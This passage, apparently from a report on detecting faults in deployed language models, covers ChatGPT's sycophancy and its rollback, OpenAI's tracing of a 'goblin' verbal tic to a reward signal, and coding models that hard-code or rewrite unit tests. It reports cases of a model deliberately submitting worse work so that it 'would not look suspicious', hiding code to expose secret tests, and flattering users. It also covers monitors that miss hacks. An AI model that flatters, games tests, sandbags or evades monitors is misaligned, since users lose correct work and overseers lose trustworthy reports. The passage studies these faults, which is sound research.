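To expose the fault, a tester needs a case where the most pleasing answer differs from the best one. Some users devised such cases themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compared ChatGPT's answers with books, search results and other chatbots, and one who posed as a different person to see whether the answer changed. Others noticed stock phrases of praise. Conlon and Schwardmann tested models more systematically by sending them the same 30 decisions twice, with the user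 leaning in opposite directions. A model that finds more arguments for whichever side the user favours is adjusting its answer to the user's view.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

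The commitment to block launches addressed the April failure most directly, because it allowed a tester's doubts to outweigh a favourable trial. The plan in the first account to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" was less convincing, because someone who grows dependent on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

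### Did the flattery decrease?

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

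The traffic figures are useful because they come from ordinary conversations, but they show only relative changes. A 70% fall could be from 20% of responses to 6%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI may also have repeated the April mistake in a milder form. If it used the same kind of grader to reward the model and to test it, the model could have learned to satisfy the grader in ways that users would still find flattering. OpenAI did not explain how much the reward and the test overlapped.

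An outside audit supports the direction of the change. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations in which another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. For half of them, research assistants pasted each message into the ordinary ChatGPT site and graded the replies. Harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were about three times as intense with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, with strong instances counted more heavily. The site tests covered only 14 conversations per version, and the graders agreed only moderately.

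The other half of the audit used the API, the connection through which software developers reach a model and most researchers test it. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as on the site. In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviours on the API outweighed its protective ones by about ten to one, but by October the protective ones dominated. An update OpenAI made on 3 October may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits it with reducing poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Whatever the cause, a test of a chatbot can go out of date within weeks even if the product's name stays the same.

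Sycophancy was still common in measurements from 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from 17 companies, and all of them gave more arguments for the view the user leaned towards than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), Stanford researchers retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished, but agreeing with the user was one of three that had grown stronger.

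The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann scored only each model's first reply. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the replies, often by pressing for a preferred answer. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. The models failed in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27%. These are not rates for everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed.

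*FIGS* is also relevant to OpenAI's Sunday-night repair. A system prompt telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of scenarios, the same prompt made the model ignore or distort the user's feelings 15.5% of the time, up from 0.9%. A prompt that also asked for warmth cut sycophancy failures to 8.2% without that side effect, although the researchers had tuned it on their own scoring rules. A company can therefore reduce flattery quickly with a prompt, but a test that measures only flattery would not show that the chatbot had become cold.

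### Harms alleged from longer use

The version that OpenAI restored in April also had problems. OpenAI internally called the withdrawn update HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company adjusted the system prompt, but later acknowledged that such changes have less effect than further training.

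Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Since HH was available for only a few days, it cannot account for crises that developed over the spring and summer.

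In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the states link the chatbot's highly agreeable design to alleged harms including reinforced delusions and emotional dependence. OpenAI points to its safeguards. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

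Individual cases cannot show how often flattery causes a crisis, because some people would have become ill anyway and may have turned to ChatGPT because they were ill. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that sycophantic advice does not always make people more extreme. Participants with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot, apparently because it gave them useful information as well as agreement. The extra-sycophantic version removed most of that benefit. But these were short conversations about economic choices, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot affects someone who confides in it for hours a day.

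### How long it took

The problem with the ChatGPT update was detected very quickly, with the first public complaints coming within about a day of release. OpenAI rolled the update back before it had fully worked out the cause, completing the rollback around 29 April and publishing a detailed explanation on 2 May. It could also replace the model for everyone at once, whereas Epic had to wait for each hospital to adopt its new sepsis model.

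OpenAI responded well to complaints, but its monitoring was less successful. Its own testers had noticed something before launch. After launch, the flattery was so frequent and obvious that ordinary users could recognise it from a single answer and share the evidence.

The milder form of flattery lasted much longer. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, not for psychological distress. Some of the emails may have concerned versions older than GG. A less sycophantic model became the default more than four months after GG's release in late March.

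The rollback seems to have left much of the flattery in place, judging by OpenAI's own figures. Months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced flattery by 69% and 75% compared with the latest GPT-4o. Few people complained about the remaining flattery the way they had about HH, and some users found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o.

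## How OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins

OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers about unrelated subjects. This fault was harmless and much easier to miss than ChatGPT's earlier flattery, which users could recognise from a single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains in unusual detail how the company found the cause, although it gives almost no absolute numbers.

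### A rise that alarmed nobody

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

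OpenAI decided at the time that this was not a major concern. Mentions had risen by 175%, to 2.75 times the starting rate, but the company did not publish that rate. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards, and most users would rarely have seen one.

Even a word that rare is easy to count in a large service's answers. At those invented rates, "goblin" would appear about 100 times in a million answers from before the launch and about 275 times in a million from after it, a difference far too large to be chance.

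### From a word to a reward signal

With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated among people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that added a system prompt asking for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so

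mentions per response, Nerdy ÷ elsewhere = (66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across users. The comparison helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it could not show that training was responsible, because a gap between groups of users can have other causes. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, which OpenAI accepted as part of the explanation, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

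To trace the habit, OpenAI staff examined answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, and checked the scores each group had received from the reward signals. Because the answers being compared were to the same task, differences in what users ask could not affect the comparison.

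Suppose a model writes four explanations of how a computer's memory works. The two that mention goblins score 0.8 and 0.7 on the Nerdy reward, and the two that don't score 0.7 and 0.6. The goblin answers score 0.10 higher on average, so training on this reward will make goblins more common, whether or not mentioning them caused the higher scores.

The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by creature mentions would do so in about half. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but it takes at least 21 to get 76.2%. With 21, an unaffected reward would score the creature answers higher in 16 or more datasets about once in 75 tries. The evidence is somewhat weaker than those odds suggest, because staff picked out this reward after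 looking at others, and the percentage does not show how large the score differences were.

The audit also doesn't establish whether the reward was higher for the creatures themselves or for a playful style that often included them. The effect on the model would be much the same either way, but the fix would differ. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, the model could develop some other mannerism after the mentions of goblins were removed.

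### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

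Tracking only how concentrated the mentions are in the Nerdy personality can miss growth that is proportional everywhere. If the rate triples both under Nerdy and elsewhere, Nerdy's rate is still 78 times as high and its share of all mentions is unchanged, so the habit looks like a stable problem in one personality.

Of the four faults, the Nerdy reward is an example of a proxy target, a score that stood in for an engaging personality. The habit's spread beyond the Nerdy prompt looks more like goal misgeneralization, although a verbal tic is hardly a goal. Training under that prompt alone does not distinguish "use creature metaphors when asked to be nerdy" from "use creature metaphors".

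Outside researchers have since tested when a habit like this spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and counted the mentions under others. The table gives averages over three training prompts.

| Training | Goblin mentions under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a particular system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
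| With no system prompt, then with the particular one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with no system prompt was enough to put goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. The second stage raised that figure by about 22 percentage points, although that stage alone had hardly spread the habit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a default persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so a habit spreads widely if training changes that default but mostly stays with an unusual character if it was trained under one. Across 120 trained models and four habits, a habit tended to spread less if the model's internal representation of the training prompt started further from that of the default (a correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other).

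These results complicate OpenAI's account. One of Zhao and colleagues' prompts was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, and training under it alone left a 62-point gap between that prompt and the rest. If ChatGPT behaved the same way, Nerdy training would not have spread the habit unless the default persona already had it or was learning it from another source.

However, the small models learned by copying examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a separate experiment, and cheating on coding tests was about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt. But that experiment does not settle the matter either, because its training prompt was an ordinary one for a programmer, not an eccentric character.

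Some evidence suggests that the default persona already had the habit. The blogger behind Ace Linguist (2026) looked through their old conversations and concluded that the mentions of goblins and gremlins began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The blogger had first taken them for deliberate imitation of humour on the social network Tumblr, where people call themselves goblins. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI also allowed that the pattern might have started before GPT-5.1. If it did, the Nerdy reward amplified an existing habit.

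### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

Developers often reuse a model's answers as training data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers, and some of those examples may come from earlier models or earlier stages of training. OpenAI described a possible feedback loop: the reward makes creature metaphors more common, some of the resulting answers become examples, and the model that imitates them becomes still more inclined to mention creatures. A simplified version is

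rate in the next model = rate in the reused answers × amplification by the reward

Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 mention goblins and the reward doubles that rate with each new model. The next model mentions them in 20 answers and the one after that in 40. If the developer removes the reward, the amplification falls to 1, so the rate stays at 40 in 10,000. To lower the rate, the developer also has to remove goblins from the examples.

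OpenAI did both, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". This supports the idea of a loop but doesn't show how much the loop contributed, because OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without those examples.

Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the ordinary rate, the earlier figures imply a fall of about two-thirds across ChatGPT. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy, so removing the trigger had not removed the habit.

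OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI then instructed the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question. The instruction became public because OpenAI had posted Codex's code publicly on GitHub, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* accurately calls the instruction a workaround, since it suppressed the habit in one product without changing the model. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

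Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain a habit during training, even if nobody has yet noticed it. They added a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt:

total loss = loss on the training task + difference between the original and new models' answers without a system prompt

Training lowers the total, so the model learns the task while keeping its default behaviour close to the original. In one model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Because the method preserves the original model's behaviour, it would not remove goblin mentions that were already part of the default.

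### How long it took

| Part of the detection lag | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first recorded sign | Less than a month | OpenAI counted the words in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1 that month |
| First sign to known cause | About four to five and a half months | OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026 and published the cause on 29 April |
| Known cause to fix | Partial fixes at once, full repair left to a later model | OpenAI changed the reward and the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training |

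The first part would be about 18 months if the habit began with GPT-4o. The second is a range because OpenAI did not date its audit. For much of that time OpenAI was not actively investigating, because staff had judged the November figures harmless. The company's account mentions no breakdown by personality until GPT-5.4.

How the third part ended is unknown. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the week before it published its explanation, so the explanation has no figures for any model trained after the repair.

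### An outside test that found almost nothing

When the Codex instruction became public, outsiders tried to reproduce the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models, with ten tries per question. When asked for a creature beginning with "G", GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time through the API, and named a gorilla, a giraffe or a gecko in the ChatGPT app. It never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester took these results as evidence against a training artefact, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation and conceded to someone who had attributed the habit to human ratings and a quirk of training.

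The questions were about creatures or fantasy, but the fault was that goblins appeared in answers about other topics. Ten tries per question were also too few to detect a rare habit.

Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had better evidence because it could count words in its own traffic. In a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, it confirmed the trend with a plot of creature words across successive GPT models. Arena's users saw GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's instruction against creatures. The plot is independent evidence of the rise, but not of OpenAI's explanation for it.

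### Faults without a keyword

Even word counts need some judgement about whether a word is relevant. After finding the goblins, OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend reporting both the share of responses that contain a phrase and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. The second figure would include an irrelevant mention of a frog in an answer about tax, but not a relevant one in an answer about pond life.

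*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay responding to OpenAI's account, argues that people noticed this fault only because it showed up as a single noun. A reward whose effects spread to other settings might instead change how often a model uses its tools, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or how it frames an ambiguous question. The essay suggests that such effects are far more common than the ones people spot. That is plausible, but a single case found by keyword cannot show how many others there are.

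OpenAI's method does not require a keyword. Staff could have another model grade each answer for, say, poor financial judgement, then compare personalities and reward signals as before. But graders make mistakes. Suppose poor judgement appears in 1% of Nerdy answers, 78 times the rate elsewhere, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of sound answers. It would then flag about 2% of Nerdy answers and 1% of the rest, so the 78-fold difference would look twofold. Nerdy answers would contain two-thirds of the real cases but make up only about 5% of the flagged answers, and staff could easily dismiss such a small share.

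*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows that researchers can trace some faults of this kind, using tools that find unintended behaviours and attribute them to training data. In one experiment, examples that rejected false claims had taught a model to reject true ones too. Removing some of those examples, or adding examples that accepted true claims, reduced the fault. The researchers could measure it without a keyword because they knew which claims were true. A developer who suspects that a model has become slightly too encouraging about risky business plans has no list of right answers to check against.

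## Coding models that satisfy the tests instead of the user

Faulty code should be easier to detect than the goblin habit, which OpenAI found by counting a word, because a computer can run the code and check the answer. Programmers do this with *unit tests*, which check that a piece of code returns the right value for particular inputs. Developers also use these tests to train models, for example by giving a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Unlike the thumbs-up ratings that encouraged ChatGPT's flattery, this reward does not depend on anyone's taste, but it is still a proxy target because code can pass the tests without solving the user's problem.

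Suppose a user wants a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Both of these functions pass:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The first applies the calendar's leap-year rule. The second answers "true" for the two leap years in the tests and "false" for everything else, so it is wrong about 2028. But because most years are not leap years, it gives the correct answer for about 76% of them, and a user who tries a few years may not notice the problem.

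Anthropic calls this *hard-coding*, and calls writing a solution that is not general enough *special-casing*. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The definitions come from an Anthropic passage that Taucher (2025) quoted on a programmers' forum.

Training makes these tricks more common whenever they pass more often than honest attempts do. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at hard problems. In 10 of them it special-cases the tests, and 8 of those pass. Of the 90 honest attempts, 45 pass. If the next version imitates only the 53 passing attempts, it will special-case the tests 15% of the time (8/53). If this process repeats with the same pass rates, the share reaches 54% after five rounds and 92% after ten.

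Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes of this kind follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of (reward ÷ average reward) with the trait

In the example, the trait is 1 for a special-cased attempt and 0 for an honest one. The covariance is 0.051, so the share of special-cased attempts rises from 10% to 15.1%. Real training does not simply copy the successful attempts. But when Soubki and colleagues trained language models with a common reinforcement learning method, their estimates closely tracked how the models' traits changed. The same equation could describe how goblins spread.

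### What Anthropic knew before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and reported in the system card, a document about the model's testing and safety, that the model occasionally special-cased to pass tests when it worked as a coding agent, for example in Claude Code. Most often it returned the expected test values directly, but sometimes it rewrote the tests to match its own output. It usually did this after trying several general solutions that failed, particularly when the tests contradicted each other. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

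Anthropic's automated classifiers, which scan transcripts for unwanted behaviour, found the pattern in records of the model's training. The company then studied it and partly corrected it before launch.

User testing had missed this behaviour. Anthropic explained that it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures on particular kinds of programming task. Suppose one session in 50 reaches that point and the model special-cases the tests in a tenth of those, or one session in 500. A trial of 300 sessions would then have a 55% chance of containing no examples. Even if one did occur, the tester could miss it because the tests would pass.

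A broader automated check also missed it. Anthropic ran classifiers over the model's written reasoning in 9,833 varied conversations and found no reward hacking, although similar monitoring had helped uncover it earlier. Even if the classifiers catch every case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The result also applies only to conversations like those in the sample, and in few general conversations has the model already failed several times to repair a program.

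The model often labelled its tricks with comments such as "special case for test XYZ", which helped the classifiers detect them. The classifiers could not rely on the model's reasoning to disclose tricks in the same way. In a separate experiment, Anthropic put clues to the answers into two sets of exam questions and measured how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the clues it had used. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the average scores were 0.30 and 0.19. For the type of clue that Anthropic labelled "reward hacking", the score was zero on both sets.

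Some users first heard of this behaviour from Anthropic. The forum discussion *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes the system card's passage about it. Anyone who later found hard-coded values in their own project was seeing a fault that Anthropic had already disclosed.

Anthropic wrote in the system card that its changes to training had "significantly reduced" special-casing in typical use, but it gave no rate from before or after, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix was good enough. It also left some of the prevention and detection to customers, advising them to ask for general solutions in the system prompt and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

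The first two parts of the detection lag therefore ended before release, but the third continued because the repair was partial. Anthropic said it was still working on the problem for future versions.

### Cheating in later models

Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, included a set of "impossible tasks" for Claude Code. If a task has no honest solution, any attempt that passes must be a trick, so testers do not have to judge whether the code is general enough. Such a test shows how a model behaves when honest work cannot succeed, which is when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was most likely to cheat, but not how often users will see cheating in ordinary work.

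The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models records that the figures first published for this test were wrong. Anthropic published the correct figures in August, in a document about a later model, and corrected the original card in September. For more than two months, anyone comparing models on this test was therefore using incorrect figures.

METR, an organisation outside OpenAI that evaluates AI models, found evidence of cheating by OpenAI's o3. It published a preliminary evaluation of o3 on 16 April 2025, and on 5 June it described increasingly clear cheating by several developers' models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. The scores were a useful warning because no legitimate solution could have earned them.

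As far as METR could tell, the models had not simply misunderstood the task. When asked, they correctly said that users would not want this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating. METR concluded that the models seemed misaligned with the user's goals. The models' answers rule out a lack of understanding, but they are weaker evidence about goals, because a model could have learned to describe good conduct from one part of its training and to cheat from another, without any single aim connecting the two.

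The behaviour continued in 2026. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point to the system cards of recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, as evidence that frontier models still reward hack. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several examples from system cards and outside tests:

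| Model | Date of report | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Got hold of the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests; highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model on the same setup |

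These findings can't be combined into a single current rate of cheating. The 5% for Claude Opus 4.8 counts episodes in which the model seemed aware of a grader, and it may have solved many of those tasks honestly. The Mythos example is a single case, but it shows that testers can miss cheating if they look only for impossible scores. The model handed in worse work because, it said, a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

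Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches can make this worse. If the monitor catches eight of every ten hacks, the other two still earn the full reward. As Hu and colleagues explain, training then favours the hacks that the monitor misses, and a monitor that worked early in training may catch almost none by the end. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments this also removed hacks that the monitor had not detected, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

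### Two goals that earn the same reward

A model that never special-cases the tests may still have learned the wrong goal. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. In one example, a model sees how to hard-code answers to the tests, but writes honest code because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the cheating. The code is what the user wanted, so a test for special-casing would not detect the wrong goal.

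In this example, the intended goal is to do what the user wants, and the other goal is to do what the *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Both goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. If the grader has a flaw and the model exploits it, the cause is a bad proxy target. If the grader is sound throughout training and the model still learns to pursue its rewards instead of what the user wants, that is goal misgeneralization, and no score from that grader will reveal it.

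To tell whether a model aims to satisfy the tests or the user, a tester needs a case where the two goals call for different behaviour, much as the sepsis researchers needed scores from before the doctors had acted. The tester could state in the prompt that the grader and the user prefer different things, but models can recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when Højmark and colleagues tried it, and submitted the code that the user preferred.

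The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained the model on them until it treated their contents as fact. To measure reward-seeking, they trained one copy of the model on documents describing a grader that favoured single quotation marks in code and users who favoured double ones, and another copy on documents with those preferences reversed. The tasks were in Python, which accepts both, so neither choice makes the code better.

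Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks that mentioned none of this. If *p* is the share of solutions that use single quotes, the result is

gap = log-odds of *p* when the grader wants single quotes − log-odds of *p* when the users want them

where the log-odds of *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sided with the users. The log-odds make it possible to compare a habit the model nearly always has with one it rarely has.

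Teaching the model only what graders prefer would not have worked, because a model that learns that graders like single quotes might reasonably guess that users like them too, and use them to please users. The team saw models make this kind of inference in early experiments. Teaching the model that graders and users have conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

### What happened during o3's training

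Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 it released. They tested three aspects of coding style and four possible authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that served as a control.

The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late versions on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This comparison is the best evidence in the study, because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have become more responsive to all of them. The trend was clear on two of the four main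 sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The team then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model cannot finish its task without breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

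| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. In the late version, the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about two in the early version. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. With the second set of beliefs, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, and it would have looked far more trustworthy than the early one on an ordinary honesty test.

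### What the implanted beliefs may distort

The method measures a copy trained on millions of words of fiction, but the conclusion is about the original. The documents may have changed more than the copy's belief about the grader. They clearly did in the promise experiment, where the early version broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent in general. This affects both copies, so the difference between them is still informative, but neither 40% nor 24% is a fair estimate of how the original would behave.

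Documents about one authority might also be more convincing than documents about another. The team matched their length, number and tone, but could not exclude other differences, which could bias any single gap. Such differences are a less likely explanation for a gap that grows during training, since every version of o3 learned from the same documents.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Copies that could recite the grader's preference when asked did not always recall it while writing code, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method finds nothing in an unfamiliar model, either the model does not seek reward or the training did not instil the beliefs. A more capable model might also detect that the belief was implanted and hide its reaction.

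To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a different known authority, and tested whether the method could identify that authority. It worked for the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users showed a slight preference for the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, which the team attributed to weak training of that model. That may be right, but the failure is awkward because the method is meant to distinguish models that please users from models that please graders.

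A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on unit tests. On one question of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in the first model, but only from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood had separately observed that the first model adopted cheating more strongly, which gives the measurement some independent support.

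The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and the first attempt to replicate it on another model found no effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was a project for a training course, and its null result has the two possible explanations given above. But reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model receives, or on which tasks, and we can't tell from one positive run.

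### Why more varied training may not help

A little variety in training helped the CoinRun agent a lot. More variety may not help against reward-seeking, because the grader scores every new task too. A new task can distinguish "reach the coin" from "run to the right", but a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will get full marks on any task, however unusual.

Greater variety in training could even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

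Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, the model can practice a trick or skill specific to that task 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, it can practice each specific skill only 100 times. The habit of asking what the grader will check is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety gives it a better chance of overtaking the specific skills. General skills such as arithmetic benefit from variety for the same reason, and most of them are welcome.

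An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, made a similar prediction using a simpler model. It assumed that reasoning about the grader improves the trained model's results on average, and that this habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. It also treated doing the task directly and reasoning about the grader as separate, so that improving at the first did not help a model that also did the second. Its author called this "probably pretty unrealistic". A reader replied that drives tied to a particular context might be easier to learn because they bring the most effective strategies to mind.

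A developer could test this prediction by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, using the same amount of computing for each copy, and then measuring the gap between grader and user in each. The o3 results don't test it because the later versions had received more training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of its variety.

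## How deployed frontier models are monitored, and which hospital methods carry over

Højmark and colleagues' method for measuring reward-seeking in o3 is too slow for checking every update to a released model, so developers depend on records of what their models do in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such monitoring alongside fixed tests, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour.

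### Searching conversations for unknown faults

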